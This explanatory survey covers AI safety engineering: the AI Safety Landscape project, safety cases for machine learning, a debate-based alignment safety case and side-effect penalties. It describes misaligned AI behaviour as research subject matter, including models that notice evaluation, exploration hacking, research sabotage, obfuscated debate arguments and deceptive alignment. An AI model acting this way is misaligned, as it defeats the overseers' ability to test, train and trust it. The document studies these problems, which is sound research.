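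Espinoza and colleagues reported that people from more than a dozen organisations had committed time to the project. They named three likely main contributors: the York programme, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and DEEL, a research project on dependable and explainable learning. None of these was mainly an alignment organisation. The chairs also planned to release a specification "in a couple of months" that would settle the project's governance and long-term upkeep, the form of the tool, and the revised categories. The next meeting was to be at IJCAI in Japan that summer.

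### Whether to include artificial general intelligence

The participants also discussed whether the map should cover AGI. The slides give reasons on each side, with no names and no decision.

The reason for including AGI was that many of its safety problems, such as value alignment and explainability, have counterparts in present-day systems, and a map without AGI would omit the links between them. The argument against including it was that AGI was still hypothetical. Some of its problems differ from those of present systems and would not appear until much more powerful systems existed, so they might matter less to engineers and regulators in the near term.

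The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the objection is about what certain readers need, and the tool was meant to show different readers different things. A regulator of medical devices could have seen the map without AGI, while a researcher could have followed the link from explaining a medical image classifier to explaining a much more general system. But the working group's volunteers had limited time and would still have had to choose which problems to give the most attention.

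The objection was also weaker in 2026 than in 2020, because a regulator would by then have more use for the part of the map that covers AI behaviour that undermines human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, described this behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing. For example, some models can now tell when they are being evaluated, which makes the results less trustworthy.

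### The specification document and the consortium

The chairs had a ten-minute slot at SafeAI on 7 February 2020 to report on the project. The call for the next AISafety workshop, planned for July in Yokohama, again included a request for position papers on the Landscape. The workshop took place online in January 2021. Its dblp contents page, *AISafety@IJCAI 2020*, lists an "AI Safety Landscape" session with a single paper, by McDermid and his York colleague Yan Jia.

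*Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (McDermid and Jia, 2020) is the most substantial work with a clear connection to the project. McDermid and Jia said that engineers and AI researchers both held regular events on AI safety, but that attendance was skewed, so the events "don't really act as a meeting of minds". In their experience, the engineers' initiatives had little effect on AI researchers, and the engineers were struggling with the subtleties of machine learning. They blamed this partly on the lack of common terms and a common framework, and proposed a three-layer model, which they nicknamed an "AI sandwich".

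The top layer is system safety. Engineers identify the hazards, derive safety requirements from them and collect the evidence into a safety case. In the middle layer, machine learning specialists choose the data, train the model and check that it does what the designers intend. The bottom layer is ordinary good practice for safety-critical software, such as coding standards and automatic checks for errors like division by zero. Requirements pass down from the top layer and evidence passes back up. McDermid and Jia also equated the alignment community's "avoiding negative side effects" with avoiding hazards, and compared its "distributional shift" with the robustness that Ashmore and colleagues had asked for.

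They tried the model on a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in the vasopressor dose can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Under the original policy, 35% of patients would have had such a change from one step to the next, compared with 2.6% under the doctors' actual decisions.

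An engineer would call the sudden change a hazard, and McDermid and Jia said one could also see it as a failure of alignment. It happened partly because the agent had no information about the previous dose, so it couldn't learn to avoid large jumps. They added the change in dose to the agent's description of the patient's state and penalized the agent in training for any change above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The share of patients with a sudden change fell to 7.87%.

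The example shows that a hazard identified by engineers can lead directly to a change in how an agent learns. It does not show that patients would do better, because McDermid and Jia measured what they had penalised and used past hospital records. Their case was also unusually easy, with one drug and a known dangerous dose change. They thought perhaps one of the most important open issues was whether researchers could map the alignment community's problems onto Ashmore and colleagues' model of a learned component's life cycle. Accepted failure rates also differ widely. Standards for critical systems may allow one unsafe failure in 10 million operating hours, whereas machine learning developers are often content with error rates of a few percent.

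McDermid and Jia, who proposed the model for collaboration, both belonged to the engineering side. The earlier study of the sepsis system came closer to a collaboration between the two communities, because Jia and Habli worked on it with Burden, Hernández-Orallo's co-author at SafeAI 2020. McDermid and Jia thought AGI was a distant prospect, but said that causal influence diagrams, a tool from AGI safety research, resembled models that safety engineers already used and might help to connect the communities.

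By February 2021 the project had been renamed the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety, or CLAIS, and Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021) invited people to join it in the closing slides of that month's SafeAI workshop. The workshop's home page still asked visitors to contribute to the Landscape, but no longer listed Landscape position papers among the kinds of submission. ConsortiumInfo.org, a directory of standards bodies and similar groups, has an entry for the *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021) dated 1 October 2021. The consortium's stated aim was still to build an interactive, consensus-based knowledge base covering terminology, technologies, research gaps and the people working on each subarea.

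That entry is the latest known trace of the project. It lists the consortium as "Active", but nobody has updated it since the day it appeared. The McDermid and Jia paper is the last known piece of research from a Landscape session. There is no known copy of the specification document or announcement that the project ended, so the reason it went quiet is unknown. The chairs had not lost touch, since seven of the eight co-wrote *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the AISafety workshop held in Vienna in July 2022.

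### The international reports

Other groups have since done parts of this work. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews what researchers know about the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them. Thirty-three governments backed the first edition, published in January 2025, and McDermid was one of its authors. The second edition came out in February 2026 (IMDA, 2026). IMDA, a Singapore government agency, helps organise a related series of meetings, which produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The *Consensus* builds on Bengio's report and is closer to what the Landscape's chairs had in mind, since it sorts research problems into categories and defines its terms.

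A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark of MIT, prepared a draft. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the final version appeared twelve days later. Most contributors came from universities, AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. The contributors included Mallah and Ó hÉigeartaigh, but none gave an affiliation with York or with a manufacturer of aircraft, cars or medical devices.

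The writers had the same difficulty with terms as the Landscape's chairs. Different authors used "non-equivalent definitions", so the writers put a glossary at the front and said that it covered only their own use of each word. This was less ambitious than a translation between the communities' vocabularies, but it produced a usable list. Several of the definitions come from systems engineering. Verification means checking whether one has built the system right, and validation means checking whether one has built the right system. Assurance is defined broadly as the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and monitoring comes under a separate heading, control.

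Part of the structure also came from engineering. The chapter on development follows what the writers call a "classic safety engineering framework", which involves specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system to meet the specification and then verifying the result. A short section on system safety refers to experience with aircraft and nuclear reactors, and covers human error, company incentives and the technology itself. The writers list methods such as event trees and bow-tie diagrams, which trace the causes and consequences of a hazard, and say that AI developers do not yet use them widely. McDermid and Jia had drawn a bow-tie diagram for the sepsis system five years earlier.

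Most of the research under these headings is nevertheless about machine learning, including reward hacking, ways to make models resist misuse, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The Singapore Consensus draws on 13 earlier lists of priorities, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues and others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not on York's Body of Knowledge. It therefore uses engineering mainly to organise research from elsewhere. This is partly because engineers normally begin with a stated use and its hazards, as McDermid and Jia did with one drug, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single stated use.

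Russell and Nitzberg, who were on the first WAISE steering committee, contributed to the 2026 edition, but none of the Landscape's eight chairs did. The new edition has a separate chapter on society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, and a companion report on AI agents gives ten principles for managing their risks. Two of these principles, runtime assurance and interruptibility, are close to topics in the workshops' original calls.

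No single map has replaced the others. Researchers at MIT maintain free online datasets and frameworks, which resemble the planned knowledge base in form but cover risks more than engineering methods. The international partnership GPAI produced another survey, *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (2025). A postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI posted a personal taxonomy, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), and a commenter said their own group had made a similar one the year before.

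Views on scope have also reversed. In 2020, participants in New York wondered whether AGI belonged on a map for engineers. The Singapore Consensus defines AGI in its glossary and discusses how people might lose control of it, but concentrates on general-purpose systems. Its 2026 edition states that self-driving cars, a main subject of the first WAISE, are out of scope.

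## Safety cases: structured arguments that a system is safe enough

Engineers at the workshops were already trying to work out what a safety case for a learning system should contain, although the alignment agendas of 2016 and 2021 did not cite one. Their work has continued at the University of York. Alignment researchers have also been writing safety cases since 2024, but some of the York engineers think these leave out much of what makes a safety case useful.

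### Claims, strategies and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace, car and health care industries adopted them later. Instead of following fixed rules, a company making a safety case chooses its own safety measures and has to show that they are enough, in a form that a sceptical outsider can challenge.

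Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Timothy Kelly described in his 1999 doctoral thesis at York. Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. Rounded boxes give the context, circles refer to evidence, and diamonds mark claims that still need support. By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

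Bragg and Habli drew such a diagram for a reinforcement learning system that keeps learning while in use. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and they support it by going through the configurations the system could be in. It may already be in a safe configuration. If a reward or penalty leads it to change its behaviour, the change must not introduce a new hazard. If that isn't possible, the system needs a safe way to reach a fail-safe state, in which it does less but still guarantees a minimum of safety.

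Bragg and Habli gave no evidence for these claims, and some of it would be hard to get. To fall back at the right time, the system needs warning signs that appear before an accident, but traditional safety metrics measure accidents that have already happened. Falling back can also be dangerous. For example, a self-driving car may be safer if it keeps control until it has slowed down than if it hands over to the driver at once. Bragg and Habli also asked whether a system could update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they called "highly contentious". *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, AISafety 2019) proposed a related framework in which machine learning supplies some of the evidence, so the case can be updated as the system's behaviour changes.

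### Training data as requirements

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers break each high-level requirement down until a programmer can turn the low-level requirements directly into code, which a reviewer can then check against them. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, pointed out that a neural network has no written requirements at that level. Its behaviour depends largely on its training data, so they proposed to treat that data as the requirements and check it just as strictly. They derived nine areas in which engineers need confidence in the data from the criteria for low-level requirements in the aviation software standard DO-178C. These areas include bias, quantity, consistency, and whether the data covers failures as well as normal operation.

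Their example is a drone that has to recognise when it has landed on rough ground, where the usual switch on the undercarriage would not work. A network reads the accelerometers, a laser altimeter and the airspeed, and decides whether the drone is in the air, on approach, landing or landed. A very smooth landing on a wet strip may produce readings like those in flight, because reflections disrupt the altimeter and the accelerometers barely register the touchdown. The data would contain similar readings with different labels, so more training on the same data wouldn't help, and the designers might have to add another sensor. If such landings were rare, someone who looked only at the network's overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

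The drone's developers would also have few recordings of real landings, especially with broken sensors, so they would have to generate artificial ones. Banks and Ashmore warn that this can amplify any bias in the original recordings.

### A worked example: the scratched lens

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* contains the fullest safety argument from the workshops, a reusable template with blanks for the details of a particular system. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues at York presented it at SafeAI 2020, which had a separate session on assurance cases.

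The main claim in the pattern is that the trained model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined operating environment. This differs from claiming that the model performs well, because safety requirements must distinguish errors by how dangerous they are, while a plain accuracy score counts all errors equally. For example, it is more dangerous for a car's camera system to mistake an adult for a tree than for a child.

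The main claim relies on descriptions of the environment, the requirements, the model, the development data and the test data, and on the results of verification. The engineer has to argue separately that each of these six items can be trusted. In each argument, the engineer names the properties the item should have, lists the activities meant to secure them, and cites evidence from those activities. For the model, the properties are good performance, robustness and interpretability.

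Picardi and colleagues give the example of a camera whose lens may get scratched. Fitted into their pattern, it looks like this:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Original requirement | Small scratches on the lens should not affect accuracy too much |
| Requirement for the model | With a scratch of up to 1 mm, accuracy is at least 0.98 |
| Main claim | The model satisfies its safety requirements in its operating environment |
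| Sub-claim about the model | The model is sufficiently robust |
| Sub-claim about an activity | Adding altered images to the training data has made the model more robust |
| Evidence | Training images with artificial scratches; test images taken through lenses scratched in a laboratory |

A critic can challenge each row on specific grounds. Laboratory scratches may differ from those that grit makes on a motorway. The artificial scratches in the training data show only that the developers tried to make the model robust, so most of the evidence that it is robust has to come from the test images. An accuracy of 0.98 allows one wrong classification in 50, and whether that is tolerable depends on the rest of the car. The pattern covers one component and has to fit into a larger argument about the whole vehicle.

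Picardi and colleagues also describe how to produce the evidence. A separate assurance team collects its own test data, looks for rare and difficult cases, and withholds the data from the developers until the model is final. The developers log every change they make in training and the reason for it. In a medical example, the team checks that the training scans come from all four models of MRI scanner in use in British hospitals. If a hospital bought a fifth scanner model, that evidence would no longer be enough, which is one reason the larger argument also has to cover monitoring and updates.

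Unlike Bragg and Habli, Picardi and colleagues left out systems that keep learning in service, because they did not expect anyone to use such systems for safety-critical work at the time. They also had no settled method for deriving a model's requirements from an analysis of the hazards, so a developer could prove that a model met its requirements even if those requirements were wrong.

### From the workshop paper to York's guidance

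Hawkins and colleagues developed the SafeAI paper's approach into the AMLAS guidance, published in February 2021. The team was the same five people who wrote the paper, plus Yan Jia. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) later presented the approach in an engineering journal as a six-stage process. The stages are close to those of the workshop paper, with one added at the start to define the scope of the case.

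York researchers have tried parts of the approach on cars. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* derives requirements for each stage of a pedestrian detector's development, using the desired properties that Ashmore and colleagues had listed. Burton, Hodge and colleagues examined the problem that Picardi and colleagues had left open, which is how to trace a model's requirements back to the safety of the vehicle. Their example was a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane.

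The York group has since widened its scope from single components to complete systems. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still work for autonomous systems but need additional methods for perception and decision-making. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reached version 1.1 in July 2026. The same people have developed the same method for the same problem since before SafeAI 2020, so this direction clearly continued. Studies by the method's own developers are weaker evidence of how many companies follow it.

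### Alignment researchers take up the safety case

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, and Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to Feakins and colleagues, both papers justified safety cases by their use in established safety-critical industries. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus then based their definitions of a safety case on the two papers.

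Clymer and colleagues wrote about catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and expected the safety argument to change as models improve. A developer can argue that a weak model is unable to do such harm. For a stronger model, the developer has to point to safeguards or to reasons to trust the model itself.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its researchers write arguments about hypothetical systems, which they call sketches, to show which evidence is still missing. They also helped write a template for arguing that a model cannot give significant help with cyberattacks.

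Companies adopted the idea in their safety policies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised similar documents.

Developers have published less. Feakins and colleagues' illustrative list of work on the subject includes three items from developers: Anthropic's safety policy, Google DeepMind's safety policy, and Anthropic's sketches for parts of a future case. None is a finished safety case for a model in use. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's risks, test results and safeguards. These can supply evidence for a safety case, but a safety case also needs an argument from that evidence to a claim about acceptable risk.

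### When debate favours the truth

The most detailed sketch of an argument for trusting the model itself uses debate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 for supervising systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two AI systems give rival answers to a question and argue before a human judge, and training rewards the system whose answer the judge prefers. The hope is that judges who couldn't find the flaw in a false answer will recognise it when the opponent points it out.

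Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a paper for SafeAI 2020, studied when this hope is justified. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of facts, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to a question is also a number between 0 and 1, which depends on some of these facts. Both debaters know all the facts. They give their answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and take turns revealing one fact at a time until each has revealed $N$ of them. The judge then calculates $\hat f$, the expected value of the correct answer given the facts revealed. The first debater's payoff is

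$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and the second debater's payoff is $-u_1$. Each debater therefore wants to be closer than the other to the judge's final estimate, and this estimate may be wrong.

If the correct answer depends on at most $N$ facts, both debaters do best by giving it, because an honest debater can reveal all the relevant facts without help. But if it depends on $N+1$ facts, the debate is one turn too short, and the error can be as large as possible in the worst case and can average 1/2.

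An honest debater can lose if the debate has too few turns. In a small example, three switches are all on, and the debaters argue over whether the number of switches that are on is odd, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each debater has two turns. The honest debater answers 1 and reveals two of the switches. The opponent answers 1/2 and reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge thinks the third switch is equally likely to be on or off, so the judge's estimate is 1/2 and the honest debater loses, with a payoff of −1/2. With three turns each, the honest debater could reveal all three switches and win.

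Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling, in which a dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to refute the correct answer, and the honest debater needs one or more turns to explain why it doesn't. If this happens often enough, the judge runs out of patience before hearing the real argument.

Their results are better for some kinds of question. If every fact is an independent piece of evidence for or against the answer, the pieces add up. Both debaters present their strongest evidence, and speaking order makes no difference. If some facts matter much less than others, a debate can come close to the truth long before it covers every fact. They also suggest a practical test. If it matters a lot which debater speaks last, the debate is probably far from the truth.

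The model is much simpler than a real debate. Its debaters never lie about facts, on the assumption that the opponent would expose the lie and the judge could check it. The judge calculates probabilities perfectly but ignores that the debaters choose their evidence strategically. The model also leaves out general claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which an opponent can attack at their weakest point. Irving and his co-authors had expected debate to work partly because of such claims, so the negative result doesn't refute their proposal, but it does show that having an opponent is not enough to make honesty the best strategy.

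### A safety case that rests on debate

Irving later joined the UK AI Security Institute and became one of the four authors of the 2025 sketch. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. They want to show that the agent won't sabotage the work, for instance by inventing results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, in which it does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The safety case makes four claims:

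1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$, while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. In this setting, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot lead to unacceptable harm.

Exploration hacking is an obstacle to the first claim. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The developer therefore needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas, such as training a second model to predict how much more reward further exploration would gain, but admit that they don't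 know how to get robust evidence and call this a major gap.

The second claim is hard to test because people can't check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, too large to run in practice, that goes through every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide at the end of each branch. The developer would have to show that a single debate gives nearly the same answer as the whole procedure would give, and that the procedure's answers would usually be true.

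Debate could fall short of the full procedure if a debater makes an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. This resembles the stalling that Kovařík and Carey described but is worse, because a few more turns would not expose the flaw. In earlier forms of debate, a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw.

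Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer form of debate in which one system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The reward rules should make obfuscation a losing strategy. The method is useful only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer, and Buhl and colleagues could not yet say how to show that this condition holds. A question like the one about the switches, where any single fact can reverse the answer, might well fail it. The system would then give no answer, which is safe but of little use to the company.

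Whether the full procedure's answers are true depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should even out over training, but shared biases will not. The judges also see only the end of a branch, so a debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Some forms of debate allow cross-examination to catch this, but the prover-estimator form does not.

For the last two claims, Buhl and colleagues use Christiano's idea of a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost and $k$ the delay before retraining. If the training objective were perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system over $T$ steps would grow no faster than

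$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

so the average loss per step would shrink over time. This doesn't help where one action could be disastrous, because retraining would come too late.

Experiments give debate limited support. Debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text the judges couldn't read. According to Buhl and colleagues, it had not done so when the debaters had little or no such advantage. Settings without that advantage matter most for the safety case, because a superhuman agent may reason better than its judges without having any extra documents to quote.

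Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong argument from the sketch with the methods of 2025, but they hope that several independent arguments, each with weaknesses, could together make a decent case. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show why independence matters. If ten safety measures each fail independently with a probability of 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, it remains 0.1. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many alignment methods share conditions in which they could fail.

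### The engineers' objections

Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote three of the four workshop papers on safety cases discussed here, also co-wrote the 2026 critique with Shaun Feakins and Phillip Morgan. They argue that alignment researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of the safety case, but few of its methods. They say that if safety cases are used because they have worked in aviation and nuclear power, a version without those industries' methods loses its justification.

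Their main complaint is that alignment researchers usually argue only about the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. For AI, these earlier decisions include which data to leave out of training and whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read. Clymer and colleagues had focused on deployment, although they said developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training.

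This criticism applies much less to the debate sketch, in which training provides the central evidence. The engineers have more reason to worry about the sketch's continued training. Picardi and colleagues had excluded learning during deployment because it raises large unsolved assurance problems, whereas Buhl and colleagues make it a condition of safety. Each update might correct errors, but it also changes the system that the earlier evidence described.

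Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards weak, because alignment researchers tend to start from a dangerous capability or a catastrophe rather than a full list of hazards. An AI system with a badly specified goal is hazardous even if the damage stays below a billion dollars. Feakins and colleagues want developers to remove each hazard if they can, reduce it if they can't, and record who accepts the remaining risk. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, this could mean removing some of the dangerous material from its training data, training it to refuse requests for such help, and adding safeguards for requests that still get through.

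Their advice is less helpful for the most extreme risks. They point out that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and recommend keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a British principle that lets a company stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the possible harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so someone would still have to decide what chance of extinction is acceptable.

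The third complaint is that some of the arguments have gaps. In the cyberattack template, Feakins and colleagues found a claim attached directly to evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence supports it. The missing explanation is a real fault, but a direct connection doesn't by itself prove that the explanation is missing. The pattern by Picardi and colleagues also attaches its main claim directly to the verification results, but it requires a separate argument for why those results are good enough.

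Feakins and colleagues drew up their own safety case to show how they would organise one. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. They divide this claim into two hazardous events: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For both, they cover controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This addresses the complaint about timing, but the evidence consists of published research on different systems, and the example does not show whether any current model could pass a safety case.

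Some of the alignment papers had already answered parts of this criticism. In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute discussed steps during development and listed how to choose the notation and the top claim among their open problems. They also suggested a separate safety case for the first phase of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this would hide how decisions in different phases affect one another. Buhl and colleagues say that the details of their sketch are hypothetical and that it is meant to identify the most important missing evidence. That is a fair defence of a research sketch, but a company couldn't use such a sketch to justify releasing a model.

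Khlaaf (2023) raised a more basic problem a year before Clymer's paper, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which became available as a preprint in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what people want a system to do, while safety means the system doesn't cause harm. A system may cause harm even when it does exactly what its designers intended.

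In one of Khlaaf's examples, a self-driving car has a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn. The related safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still cause a collision. To find such dangers in general-purpose AI, Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which a system should operate, as engineers do for automated vehicles, and assessing its risks within them.

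The first three claims in the debate sketch concern whether the agent gives correct answers, which is a requirement in Khlaaf's sense, and only the fourth concerns harm. An agent could correctly answer a question from an employee who wants to misuse the result. Buhl and colleagues address this by restricting and monitoring the questions, and debate training can't replace those controls. However, they define an alignment safety case as an argument that a system won't take actions that lead to egregious harm. This definition is narrower than safety in general, but it doesn't confuse safety with good intentions, which is the mistake Khlaaf criticises.

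### Whether developers should write safety cases at all

Feakins and colleagues want developers to respond to the weaknesses of safety cases by following the engineering tradition more closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, instead argued in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's thinking about risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to show that a model is safe knows its conclusion in advance and may look harder for evidence that supports it.

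Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", meaning that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Charles Haddon-Cave discussed it in his 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. The review also considered replacing safety cases with risk cases, a proposal that Britain's Ministry of Defence later rejected. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism therefore applies mainly to how alignment researchers have used the method.

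This reply addresses the lack of evidence better than the incentive to reach a favourable conclusion. A company has that incentive throughout development too. Picardi and colleagues' separate assurance team, with test data the developers have never seen, would partly counter it. The team would be more effective if it could also delay a release.

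## Penalties for side effects

A safety case covers only the hazards somebody has identified. Some alignment researchers at the workshops wanted agents that would also avoid damage nobody had listed in advance. In their standard example, designers reward an agent for carrying a box across a room as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the agent knocks it over. As with the warehouse robot's parcels, a negative reward for breakages covers only the objects the designers have thought of.

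Forbidding all irreversible actions doesn't work either. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette and can't do so without breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward instead of imposing a ban. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

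Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The baseline state $s'_{t+1}$ is the state to compare it with, for example the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ gives how much the two states differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that difference. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the agent saves by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

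The AISafety 2019 proceedings contain two ways to measure the deviation: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Attainable utility preservation built on the first version of the relative reachability paper, and the revised version of that paper then adopted a form of the newer method's baseline.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind measured damage by what the agent could no longer bring about. They define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

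$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that the policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The value is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, lower if $y$ is further away, and 0 if no policy leads there. If $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter, and $R$ is the agent's best chance of ever getting to $y$.

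An obvious penalty is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum as soon as there is no way back, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead looks at all the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big)$$

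The sum runs over every state $x$ of the environment, and $m$ is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

Suppose the agent can be on the left or the right of a room, and the vase can be whole or broken. That makes four states. Let $\gamma_r = 1$, and let the baseline be the agent standing still on the left with the vase whole, from where it could reach all four. If it walks round the vase, it can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0. If it walks through the vase, it loses the two states in which the vase is whole:

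$$d_{RR} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the detour reduces the agent's reward by one point and the penalty applies once, the agent takes the detour whenever $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta > 1$, so $\beta$ must be above 2. If an omelette is worth 50 points and breaking the eggs also incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta$, the agent still cooks as long as $\beta$ is below 100.

With two vases there are eight states. The penalty is 4/8 for breaking one vase and 6/8 for breaking both, so the measure distinguishes more damage from less. But each further broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, and the tenth adds less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people value, which might help, but someone would have to supply the weights or teach them to the agent.

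### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, measured the agent's ability to pursue other goals rather than its ability to reach particular states. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. A correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the factory. Designers can't tell the agent to preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, because they haven't specified that goal yet. But spilt paint gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue a random selection of them will probably stay able to pursue the correct one too.

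The designers choose a set of $n$ auxiliary rewards, $R_1$ to $R_n$, which can be random. For each of them the agent learns a Q-value, $Q_i(s, a)$, the total discounted reward it could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on pursued only $R_i$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty and the agent's new reward are

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

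$$R_{\text{new}} = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{C}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a), \qquad C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

$R$ is the reward for the task, and $\lambda$ serves the same purpose as $\beta$ above. Dividing by the scale $C$ keeps the penalty from depending on whether the auxiliary rewards are measured in ones or thousands.

In the room with one vase, one auxiliary reward could give a point for every step that ends with the vase whole, and another could give a point for every step that ends with the agent on the left. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing still on the left has a value of 10 under each reward, so the scale is 20. Walking round the vase to the right keeps the first value at 10 but lowers the second to 9, because the agent needs a step to get back. The penalty is 1, or 0.05 after scaling. Walking through the vase lowers the first value to 0 and the second to 9, so the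 penalty is 11, or 0.55 after scaling. A random reward wouldn't be specifically about the vase, but it would assign different values to states with and without one, so breaking the vase would usually change what the agent could achieve.

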